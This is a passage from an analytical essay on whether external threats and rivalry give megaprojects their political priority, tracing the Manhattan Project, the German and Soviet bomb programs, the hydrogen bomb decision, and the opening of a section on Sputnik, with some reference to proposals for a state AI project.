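# External rivalry and threat as the source of political priority for megaprojects

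## What it means to say that rivalry gives a megaproject its priority

Governments have sometimes given a single technical project enormous sums and unusual freedom from ordinary rules. The two standard examples, both American, are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, and the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Officials justified the bomb by the war against Germany, which they feared was building one too, and the Moon landing by the contest with the Soviet Union.

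People with other problems have wanted the same treatment ever since. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, lists calls for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements, and finds that the phrase began to spread only after the Soviet Union fell. Most of these appeals involve no enemy. Proposals for a state AI project, a program that a government would fund and direct to build the most capable AI before a rival does, are an exception. Whether having an enemy matters depends on what rivalry did for the original projects. It may have started them, sustained their funding, or made them succeed, and each claim needs its own evidence.

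### The terms

A megaproject is usually defined as one that costs at least a billion dollars. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, adds that such projects take many years, involve many public and private parties and affect millions of people, so the Olympics and a high-speed railway both qualify. The cases relevant to rivalry are a narrower group of single technical projects, such as Apollo, that are so expensive that top government leaders have to decide on them repeatedly. Logsdon (2019), in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*, describes not only the one speech most people remember but a series of decisions, including White House reviews of Apollo's cost and schedule in 1962 and 1963.

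The Manhattan Project was a crash program, a project that accepts waste and parallel failures in order to finish as early as possible. Nobody could be sure which route to bomb fuel would work at scale, so the project built uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington (Stine 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). By Wellerstein's figures, the two sites took around 80 percent of all spending, and the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4 percent.

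Much of the research defining political priority comes from global health. The usual definition there, from Shiffman and Smith and quoted in *How integration of refugees into national health systems became a global priority*, is that leaders give an issue active attention and back it with money, people and technical resources. *Political Prioritisation for Performance-Based Financing at the County Level in Kenya* turns this into observable signs, namely sustained concern in public and in private, actual policies, and matching resources. Both versions require the resources to be in proportion to the severity of the problem. For megaprojects that requirement should be left out, because people often disagree about whether the danger justified the money. Political priority then means a government's willingness to give a project money, people and exemptions ahead of competing claims. Budgets and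 formal priority ratings are better evidence of it than speeches. President Jimmy Carter called the energy effort of the 1970s the "moral equivalent of war", a line quoted in Stine's Congressional Research Service report, yet federal energy research at its peak took only a quarter as large a share of the economy as Apollo had.

Military planners usually treat a threat as capability plus intention, as Echevarria (2026) notes in *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival*. But decisions depend on what decision-makers believe. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson make the same point in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* about the Soviet Union, which may look less formidable in hindsight than it did to the officials who had to respond. An external threat is therefore a danger from another state that decision-makers believe in, whether or not it is real. For example, fear of a German atomic bomb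 drove American scientists to act, although Germany never committed the people or materials to produce one.

Rivalry lasts longer than a threat. Echevarria adds a history of hostile behavior to capability and intention, while Colaresi and colleagues require both competition and a perceived military threat, and show that either can exist without the other. Israeli leaders may fear attacks launched from Lebanese territory without regarding the Lebanese state as a competitor, while France and Germany have competed for leadership in Europe since 1955 without fearing each other's armies. Because some megaprojects served prestige more than defense, a looser definition suits them better, in which rivalry is a lasting contest with another state over power or prestige, with or without immediate danger. The United States and the Soviet Union were in such a contest with their space programs.

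Race framing presents a rivalry over a technology as a contest that one country will win by finishing first. Kennedy used it in a recorded meeting in November 1962, when he told his advisers that the Moon program was "in a sense a race". Logsdon adds that the Soviet Union had not yet decided to send anyone to the Moon.

### From a shock to a standing program

When a rival does something alarming, the event dominates the news and the attention of senior officials, and for a short while one problem stands out from the others. The event does not supply a plan, so somebody must already have a project ready, as NASA did in 1961. Logsdon (1970), in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, observed that successful policies seldom originate in a crisis. More often, the crisis ends an argument that has gone on for years and lets leaders pick a side.

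Next a leader has to commit. The commitment settles a dispute among agencies and advisers, and it makes retreat harder, because the leader would now be responsible for a failure. A leader can also decline to commit, as President Eisenhower did when he chose not to race the Soviet Union after it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. Logsdon's *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the American surge instead to the first human spaceflight, in 1961.

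A committed leader can then loosen the limits. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, warned President Roosevelt that defending the bomb's budget before a congressional committee would ruin the project's secrecy, and Roosevelt paid for the early work out of discretionary funds. Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but according to Wellerstein it cost about $2 billion. By February 1944, congressional leaders had given the War Department essentially a "blank check", as Stine describes it, for a project they knew almost nothing about.

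The overrun alone does not show that a threat was at work, since Flyvbjerg finds that nine in ten megaprojects exceed their budgets, in peacetime and on every continent with data. The war let the project's managers overspend fivefold without having to defend the project in open debate. Threats also relax the usual constraints to different degrees. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised in April 1961 that winning in space would take measures so far acceptable only in a national emergency, but Logsdon concludes that Apollo's early budgets went through the normal process.

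The contracts that follow create more supporters. Flyvbjerg explains that coalitions form around megaprojects because the projects offer engineers a technical adventure, politicians a monument, and firms and unions a great deal of paid work. Logsdon reports that Vice President Lyndon Johnson and NASA's administrator, James Webb, shaped Apollo to keep the existing aerospace constituency and build a larger one.

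These supporters can outlast the alarm that brought them together. Institutional momentum is the tendency of a project to continue because agencies, contractors, regions and careers depend on it. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (2013) describes how it builds up as time and money already spent make a decision harder to reopen, interest groups apply pressure, and officials continue a failing project to avoid admitting the failure in public. The project's purpose may change in the meantime. Wellerstein notes that the atomic bomb began as a deterrent against Germany and ended as a weapon for use on Japan.

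These later steps can happen without an enemy, which makes a project's survival hard to explain. Road and rail projects become hard to cancel in the same way. A program that continues for decades after a scare may have lasted because the scare was so frightening, or just because so many districts had contracts.

### Logsdon's four conditions

After the Moon landing in July 1969, newspaper columnists concluded that the United States could solve its problems on Earth with the same will and concentration. Logsdon examined what had made the 1961 decision to go to the Moon possible and identified four conditions for an "Apollo-like" commitment.

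1. Decision-makers know, with high probability, that the objective is technically feasible at the time they choose it.
2. The objective has already been through enough political debate to show who supports it, who opposes it and how strong each side is.
3. A dramatic "occasion for decision", such as a crisis arising from a foreign or domestic challenge, makes action politically possible.
4. The people in office favor large government ventures with distant payoffs, and have the skill to pick their moment.

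On this account, a foreign threat is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to give a megaproject priority, since a domestic challenge could also provide the dramatic occasion. A threat leads a political system that otherwise moves in small steps to make a large decision, provided engineers and advocates have done their work beforehand. The feasibility condition excludes many goals. Kennedy could expect a reliable answer because he was asking an engineering question, but nobody could have given him one about ending racial prejudice or defeating an insurgency.

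Logsdon derived these conditions from a single case, and the atomic bomb fits them badly. Roosevelt approved the bomb while its scientists were still unsure how to make the fuel, and secrecy ruled out public debate. Later civilian projects also suggest that feasibility is a less strict requirement than the 1970 wording implies. *The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin, 2026) contrasts the Human Brain Project, which spent ten years and €1 billion without achieving its aim of simulating a whole brain, with the Human Genome Project, which also began without adequate technology but made developing it the first goal. The conditions are better read as a description of the safest route through open politics than as a law. Logsdon came to doubt how often anyone could meet them. In his 2019 essay he called his earlier confidence remarkably optimistic or remarkably naïve, "probably both", and leaned toward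 seeing Apollo as almost unique.

In a footnote to the 1970 paper, Logsdon wrote that if an issue is ripe and no crisis comes along, one could be "Machiavellian" and suggest that leaders can fairly easily create one. He doubted that a manufactured crisis would unite diverse interests as well as a real one, and left the matter for others to examine. Threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, is a milder form of the same thing. Where it happens, threat and priority still appear together in the record, but the causation is reversed, because officials want the project first and find the threat afterwards. Unlike speeches, dated private documents can sometimes establish which came first, if they show whether officials were alarmed before they had a project to sell and whether they told one another what they told the public.

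### Measuring priority

Dollar totals are a poor way to compare the priority of projects from different decades. Stine puts Apollo's cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, Logsdon's essay in Issues in Science and Technology puts it at $151 billion in 2010 dollars, and The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which counts the whole lunar effort, gives $338 billion after inflation. Measuring a project's cost as a share of the economy avoids most of this problem. In CBS News' *Apollo 11*, the space-policy analyst Casey Dreier calls this kind of comparison "a statement of economic priority".

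Stine wrote for members of Congress who were considering a concentrated push on energy research, and compared that research with the two famous programs. The most useful figures are the shares in each program's peak funding year.

| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Average per year (2008 dollars) | Peak-year share of federal spending | Peak-year share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
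| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The bomb and the Moon landing took the same share of GDP in their peak years. Apollo's share of federal spending, 2.2 percent, was twice the bomb's mainly because the peacetime budget was smaller relative to GDP. The two columns together imply that federal spending was roughly 40 percent of GDP in the bomb's peak year and 18 percent in Apollo's. Apollo's larger share of the budget is therefore not evidence that Washington wanted the Moon landing twice as much as the bomb. The 4.4 percent that writers often quote for 1966 is the share for NASA as a whole.

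The Manhattan Project figures are approximate. A note in the Congressional Research Service report puts the program's peak in 1946, after the war, which is odd because Wellerstein reports that its workforce peaked at around 125,000 in June 1944. Shares of spending also leave out advantages that a government grants without paying for them, such as priority access to scarce materials or exemption from audits.

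The gap between energy research and the bomb and Moon programs does not isolate the effect of threat either. The danger behind energy research was largely economic, but Stine's report describes other differences too. The bomb and the Moon landing each had one clear goal and one customer, the government, while energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell on a private market.

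### Three claims and what each predicts

The most modest claim is that threat starts megaprojects. If so, a project that leaders had refused or neglected should receive much more money and authority soon after a shock. A budget that was already rising before the shock is evidence against the claim, as is a shock that no project follows. The claim makes no prediction about the years after the danger passes. Two rivals under the same pressure should both begin comparable projects. If only one does, the explanation must be domestic, perhaps what its engineers thought feasible or who held office.

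If threat also sustains projects, annual funding should rise and fall with the perceived threat, even when the work is going well. Cuts or cancellation should follow once the threat fades; if a project continues under a new justification, that suggests institutional momentum is sustaining it instead. Two rivals should scale back at about the same time when tension between them eases. The drop should be steeper for projects framed as races because, as Logsdon told CBS News, "Once you win the race, there's no need to keep racing." But a race tends to end when construction does, and spending on any construction project falls once it is finished. Stine found a rapid rise and decline in all three programs, including energy. The informative cases are therefore projects still unfinished when the rival weakens or disappears.

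The strongest claim is that threat makes projects succeed. Urgency can bring funding for parallel attempts and attract the best people. It can also do damage. Wellerstein blames wartime haste and secrecy for leaving the United States without a coherent atomic policy in 1945. If the claim holds, projects begun under threat should reach their goals sooner and more often than comparable projects without one, and technical progress should slow if the threat fades midway. Two rivals under the same pressure should also both succeed, so if one fails, pressure alone cannot explain the other's success. Programs that succeeded without a rival, such as the Human Genome Project, show that threat is not necessary, though it might still help.

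Any such comparison needs a fixed definition of success. The Channel Tunnel works well as a railway but, by the estimate Flyvbjerg gives, cost the British economy $17.8 billion more than it returned. Planners of a crash program accept waste from the outset, so the fair test is whether the program reached its stated technical goal, and when. The choice of cases matters just as much, because people remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, and a sample of famous projects will make threat look more productive than it was.

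## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939 to 1952

The atomic bomb is a useful case because several countries that fought in the Second World War considered building one, but only the United States finished one before the war ended. By 1942, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*, scientists in France, Germany, Britain, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had all asked their governments to support research into the military uses of uranium.

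### From the Einstein letter to a crash program

At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, and he feared that Germany would use one to make a bomb. He drafted a letter of warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The two men asked for much less than the Manhattan Project: regular contact between the government and the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and money for laboratory work.

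Roosevelt responded by setting up a small Uranium Committee. Wellerstein puts American spending on fission research from 1939 to 1941 at about $15 million. The Army spent that much every six days in 1944. During those two years Germany conquered Poland and France and bombed British cities, so the danger became much greater while the American program stayed small. Bush and his colleague James Conant understood the physics well enough, but they doubted that anyone could produce the enriched uranium at a reasonable cost, and they wanted the scientists for other war work.

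The push came from Britain. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less enriched uranium than their colleagues had thought. Their figure was too low, but the physics was right and officials could act on the result. The MAUD Committee, a British group that followed up the calculation, concluded in 1941 that a bomb would be very risky for wartime Britain to attempt but feasible for the United States or Germany. It sent its conclusions to Washington, where little happened. That summer the physicist Mark Oliphant went to the United States to find out why and won over Bush and several leading American scientists.

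Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* dates Roosevelt's approval of the atomic program to 9 October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The work that autumn was still research, meant to show that the fuel could be made. Bush recommended an all-out effort in the summer of 1942, partly because the technical prospects had improved and partly because he believed the Germans might be ahead. Wellerstein considers that belief sincere. Roosevelt approved the construction plans by the end of the year.

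Fear of Germany was present from the first letter, but large sums followed only after a calculation suggested that a bomb could be built. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because fear may have prompted the calculation. Wellerstein writes that Frisch and Peierls especially dreaded a Nazi bomb, while *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) attributes the pair's work to scientific curiosity. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum supports Wellerstein's account, since in it they discussed what Britain should do if Germany got the weapon first.

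The structure of the American government mattered as well. Bush passed information about the bomb to Roosevelt, who approved a vast program apparently without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein thinks that a more ordinary process involving more people could easily have delayed or stopped the project.

### Ratings and money

Wartime agencies rationed American industrial capacity through priority ratings, and manufacturers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the atomic bomb project, set out its own ratings in an official history.

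| Date | What the project received |
|---|---|
| 25 July 1942 | A base rating of AA-3 |
| 26 September 1942 | Authority to put the top rating, AAA, on individual orders where justified |
| 22 March 1943 | A base rating of AA-2X |
| 23 June 1943 | Permission to rate its purchases of machine tools and capital equipment without prior approval |
| 1 July 1944 | A base rating of AA-1 |

The base ratings understate the project's standing. Officials kept them level with those of other war construction so nobody would wonder what the Army was building, and they used the AAA authority when something important was held up. General Leslie Groves obtained that authority in his first days in charge. According to a history from Y-12, one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, he went to the office of Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, with a letter already written for Nelson to sign. When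 Nelson resisted, Groves told him he would go to Roosevelt.

Even so, the project did not always take precedence over other programs. The plan that Roosevelt approved in June 1942 reserved the highest priority for the plants that looked most promising and would interfere least with other urgent work. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent more than 12,000 tons of silver for the magnet windings at Y-12. The B-29 bomber cost about $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for the bomb, and by the figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb. The bomb's priority is clearer from its exemptions than from its budget, and from the willingness of a few officials to commit so much to something that might fail.

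Complete spending figures by calendar year are harder to assemble. Brookings puts total spending from 1942 to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion and names 1944 as the most expensive year. Wellerstein's monthly figures fit a 1944 peak better than the 1946 peak in Stine's report. Wellerstein's average of $2.5 million a day implies roughly $900 million for 1944 alone, which leaves a little under $1 billion of the Brookings total for 1942, 1943 and 1945 together.

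Much of the money went toward speed. The builders skipped the pilot plants that normally come between a laboratory and a factory, which led to shutdowns and continual troubleshooting, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month. One uranium plant had constant operating problems, another lacked a working barrier for its main process, and the plutonium reactors did not have enough fuel.

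Spending and the base rating therefore peaked about two years after the decision to build, when Allied armies were already ashore in France. Such a delay is expected in any large construction program, so annual spending is a poor measure of how frightened leaders were in a given year. Decisions to start, expand or stop a program are better evidence.

### Germany in the same war

Germany had a head start. Its army took over a group of physicists, the Uranium Club, as soon as the war began. In February 1942 the Army Ordnance Office reviewed their work and decided it did not deserve a major effort. The project went back to a civilian research council and remained a small program of reactor research. Its budget for the whole war was an estimated 10 million marks, according to Popp and colleagues.

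The war made Germany willing to spend on a new weapon, and the country could pay for a megaproject, but the war did not determine which weapon its leaders chose. The V-2 rocket cost about 2 billion marks, which Popp and colleagues estimate was about as heavy a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project's $2 billion was on the American one. By their account, Albert Speer, the munitions minister, started the V-2 program only after concluding in June 1942 that an atomic bomb was hopeless. The program used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced laborers, a third of whom died.

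Historians disagree about why Germany did not prioritize the bomb. Wellerstein describes an informed choice by German officials, who knew that a bomb was feasible in principle but judged it too slow, costly and risky, and expected to win the war before it could matter. Mark Walker argues that the scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had, and that the army saw little need for a wonder weapon while it was winning and could support only short-term projects afterward.

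Popp and colleagues dispute Walker's account, arguing that nobody in Germany ever worked out how a bomb would function, so the government never had a proposal to accept or reject. They point to the army's report for the February 1942 review, which praises plutonium as a future explosive in its introduction and conclusion but contains no work on it in the technical chapters. They also cite the Farm Hall transcripts, secret British recordings in which captured German physicists react to the news of Hiroshima and show surprising ignorance of how a bomb works. This is hard to reconcile with Wellerstein's remark that the Germans had estimated the fuel requirement more accurately than Frisch and Peierls. Perhaps some Germans had a reasonable figure but no one had developed it into a design.

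On either account, being at war was not enough to give a bomb project priority. The timing also suggests that a severe threat can work against a slow project. Popp and colleagues calculate that Germany's only chance, and a poor one, was to start a plutonium program by about the middle of 1940. Germany had just defeated France then, and a bomb looked unnecessary. By December 1941 the war in the Soviet Union was going badly, and the government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war. The United States, with its factories out of reach of enemy bombers, could wait three years for results.

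The German case does not, however, test whether fear of a rival's bomb is sufficient, because Germany, though fighting in the same war as the United States, seems not to have had that fear. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it knew nothing of the American one, since officials might have heard reports and disbelieved them. But he has concluded elsewhere that German intelligence inside the United States barely functioned and missed several prominent leaks.

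Britain is a better test. Its scientists feared a German bomb and had calculated that a bomb was feasible before the Americans did, but its government did not build one during the war because the country could not spare the industry. It sent its scientists to join the American project instead. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Japan's small program could not keep a high priority as materials ran short. The United States feared a German bomb for two years without acting at scale. By 1942, it was set apart by a believable estimate, an enormous economy and an adviser with direct access to the president.

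### The German threat fades

Evidence that Germany had no crash program began to build up early. Peierls read the German physics journals in the first years of the war and saw no sign of a project large enough to absorb the country's scientists. In August 1942 he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs surveyed the recent papers again and found little to alarm them. Popp and colleagues count some 500 wartime publications on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals, many by people a bomb project would have needed.

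According to the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the project founded, British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not accept this. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, examined a paper by two of Werner Heisenberg's co-workers. Taken at face value, it suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned the project's security officer that they might be feigning ignorance.

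His caution was reasonable. If the reassuring evidence was wrong, the Allies might lose the war, whereas continuing to worry cost only money. Some evidence was also less reassuring, such as how quickly the Germans had repaired a Norwegian plant producing heavy water, a material useful in reactors, after the Allies attacked it (HistoryNet). But the same comparison of risks would have justified doubting almost any reassuring intelligence short of an inspection, which is why a belief in a rival's secret project can survive for years without support.

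Groves sent a team called the Alsos mission into Europe behind the advancing armies to look for German atomic work. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where several German physicists had been teaching, and seized their papers. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

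Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He explained in a 1985 essay, excerpted by the Nuclear Museum as *Rotblat Account*, that he had joined only to prevent a Nazi victory and saw no purpose in staying once it became clear, toward the end of 1944, that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Wellerstein (2012) cautions in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the usual story of a purely ethical resignation is too simple. By Rotblat's account, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union, conceded that it was worthless, and still made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving. He agreed to tell people that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

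After Germany surrendered in May 1945, work continued toward the first test in July. The main organized dissent came from Chicago, where a committee of project scientists under James Franck, a refugee from Germany, submitted a report in June. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. In July Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman. They reminded him that the project had begun as a defense against Germany, and asked him to make the decision himself and not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender.

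Neither group asked for the work to stop. They were arguing about how to use a weapon they expected to exist within weeks. Wellerstein finds that the people in charge never took the Chicago proposals seriously. There had been no comparable debate in the six months between Strasbourg and the German surrender, when the original reason for building the bomb had disappeared.

### Why the work went on

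The war with Japan is the best-documented explanation. The Military Policy Committee, which took charge of the project in September 1942, had authority over both the manufacture of atomic bombs and "the plans for their use as a weapon", in the words of a status report held by the National Security Archive. In May 1943 the committee discussed where to drop the first bomb, and its members favored the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific. Germany was still a threat at the time, eighteen months before Alsos reached Strasbourg.

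Japan did not replace Germany as a rival in building the bomb. According to CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to make one. The project's justification changed from building the bomb before an enemy did to ending the war, which was reason enough for officials who had to answer for American casualties.

The money already spent also mattered, although its effect is easy to overstate. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project was too large and costly to stop. They cite no document for this judgment, but in a March 1945 memorandum James Byrnes, the director of war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation and criticism. The memorandum is direct evidence that officials worried about having to explain the cost. But someone who ignored past spending would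 also have wanted to continue, since the plants were built or nearly built and the remaining expense was small compared with the possible benefit. Institutional momentum and a calculation of future costs and benefits both favored finishing, so the decision to finish does not show which had more influence.

The evidence that the Soviet Union was a motive for building the bomb mainly concerns Groves. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, but he published this four decades later and admitted that he was not sure of the exact words. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took over the project, though by then there was little risk in saying so. The two statements support each other, and Groves probably did think this way, but they do not establish that Roosevelt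 funded the bomb for that reason.

Scientists' reasons for staying on the project were separate from the government's reasons for funding it. Among scientists who had qualms, the reason Rotblat heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and meant to argue about the bomb's use after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no such qualms and were content to leave the decision to someone else. He had left in protest, which may have affected his recollection, but *CERN Courier* also reports that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to continue.

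Secrecy made it harder for those few to find one another. Rotblat could not discuss his departure, and Wellerstein estimates that fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime atomic policy. Anyone could follow Germany's collapse in the newspapers, but secrecy prevented a general discussion of what it meant for the project and kept Congress from asking.

Germany's defeat in 1945 is an imperfect test of whether threat sustains a megaproject, because the United States was still at war with Japan. Japan's surrender is a somewhat better test, and the program's priority did fall after it. More than 10,000 workers left in September 1945 alone, monthly spending fell quickly, and the production plants deteriorated so much that Wellerstein describes the American program as languishing until the late 1940s. Some of the drop would have happened anyway as construction ended, but that is a weaker explanation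 for the neglect of plants the government still intended to use.

Belfield argues that the race with Germany was an illusion and that the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons into the world perhaps a decade early. He reasons that without their advocacy there would have been no crash program, and that spending on the same scale would have been harder to justify after the war. He offers this conclusion as a warning to people working on AI.

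He is right that Germany was not racing, and Wellerstein's view of the American bomb as an improbable outcome supports the claim that advocacy mattered. The "decade" is a guess, because it depends on what the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would have done after 1945 with a discovery known to physicists everywhere. Whether the Americans can be blamed for the error also depends on the date. Roosevelt expanded the research in October 1941, several months before the German army turned down a bomb program, so no intelligence service could have reported a firm German refusal in time for his decision. Bush recommended the crash program in the same summer that Speer gave up on one. The case for blaming the Americans is stronger for 1943 and 1944. Groves did send the Alsos mission to look for evidence on the ground, but Popp and colleagues believe that the United States probably never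 made a systematic study of the open German literature, which Peierls had already studied in Britain and found reassuring.

### Hiroshima and the Soviet bomb

Soviet spies had reported on the British and American work since early in the war, and from 1943 the Soviet Union had its own small program under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Stalin knew that two allies were building an atomic bomb, but he did not commit large resources to the Soviet program while German armies were on Soviet soil.

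Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, in charge of a special committee with almost unlimited claims on labor and materials. Within a few months, the American bomb had become a visible danger, its use had shown that the technology worked, and the end of the war had released men and factories. The decision is hard to explain by the threat alone, because earlier intelligence had so little effect.

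The crash program took four years. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb that closely followed the American design. Belfield attributes the speed to espionage on an immense scale, and notes that American officials had expected the Soviets to need about a decade. Stolen information certainly saved time and prevented some wrong turns, but it could not supply the uranium, reactors or workforce, which the Soviet government had to find in a devastated country. The project is good evidence that a threatened state can sustain a megaproject despite great hardship for its own people. It is weaker evidence about invention under pressure, because the Soviets already knew the answer to the hardest question, whether a bomb could be built.

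### The decision on the hydrogen bomb

American scientists had been thinking since 1942 about a far more powerful weapon, the "Super", in which an atomic bomb would ignite a fusion reaction in heavy hydrogen. The physicist Edward Teller, its chief advocate, wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that if such a weapon was possible, they could delay it by some years but not prevent it. His project received modest support for four years.

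The Soviet atomic test prompted new attention to the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, when Washington was already alarmed. The physicist Herbert York, later the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the blockade of Berlin and the Communist victory in China together looked to many people in the West like the advance of a single hostile bloc. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the Manhattan Project's facilities, began to review its entire program. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that they could not agree among themselves about the Super.

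They had asked their scientific advisers first. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on technical grounds. The bomb would need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make, and only a full test could show whether a given design worked. The members nonetheless gave a concentrated program a better than even chance of success within five years. They objected more strongly to the weapon itself, because its power had no upper limit, a single bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles, and any use would kill civilians on a vast scale.

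The committee saw the same threat in the Soviet bomb as Teller did, but thought other projects would meet it better. It recommended new reactors, more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and urgent studies of how to produce more atomic explosive. It even advised the commission not to dismiss projects for being expensive.

They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. A majority of six wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and argued that, even if it might, an American program would not deter a Soviet one. If the Soviets used such a weapon, they added, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" but preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought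 that the United States could probably detect a violation without inspectors, because developing the weapon would require a test.

All eight committee members opposed a crash program, and the majority opposed the program altogether. People later described the committee's advice as opposing only a crash program. When a lawyer asked Oppenheimer at his 1954 security hearing whether that was true of the majority statement, he replied, "No. It opposed the program" (Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*). He also maintained that the committee had told the commissioners its opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

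Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, soon replied in a letter to Truman that moral arguments would not restrain a government of atheists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the country would be in an intolerable position if the Soviet Union had the weapon and it did not. Neither reply fully answered the committee's military argument about retaliating with atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs were concerned with the political effect on allies, the American public and Moscow if the United States came second, while the committee had considered world opinion mainly as a reason not to go first. Much of the disagreement was about whether the United States needed to match a rival's weapon or only to be able to punish its use.

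On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers for about seven minutes to discuss whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. An official who was present later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, was told that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. Truman announced that the Atomic Energy Commission would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and in March he made the program a matter of the highest urgency.

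Nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible, and that a shortage of people was severely limiting the theoretical work. Meanwhile, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others were making Teller's original design look hopeless. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate store of fusion fuel, and most of the technical doubts soon disappeared. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a device based on this design, with a yield of about 10 megatons, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

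Truman had therefore committed the government to a goal before anyone knew whether it was feasible, which Logsdon's first condition would rule out. Pressure from the Soviet test kept talented people on the problem and brought them computers. Without that pressure, they might have taken longer to find the answer. The pressure is harder to credit for the idea itself, which came after the favored approach had been failing for a year.

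The committee's majority was wrong about the decade, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953 and a true two-stage weapon in November 1955. It was right that an American program would not deter a Soviet one. Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues had been working on the problem since 1948, and Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His account also counts against the hope that a pledge would have ended the contest. The committee looks better on the military question, because two weeks after the 1952 test the United States exploded an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of the following summer. York judged in the 1970s that the committee had been basically correct and that the United States could have waited without serious danger.

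## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Six weeks earlier it had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The United States relied on bombers and did not complete a successful ICBM test until November 1958.

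### What Sputnik showed, and what Eisenhower knew

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except send out a radio signal, but putting it into orbit took a powerful rocket. Wolfensberger (2007) recounts in *From Sputnik to the Moon* that President Eisenhower conceded at a press conference on 9 October that Soviet rockets could now send a warhead thousands of miles, though the Soviets had not yet solved the problems of re-entry and accuracy.

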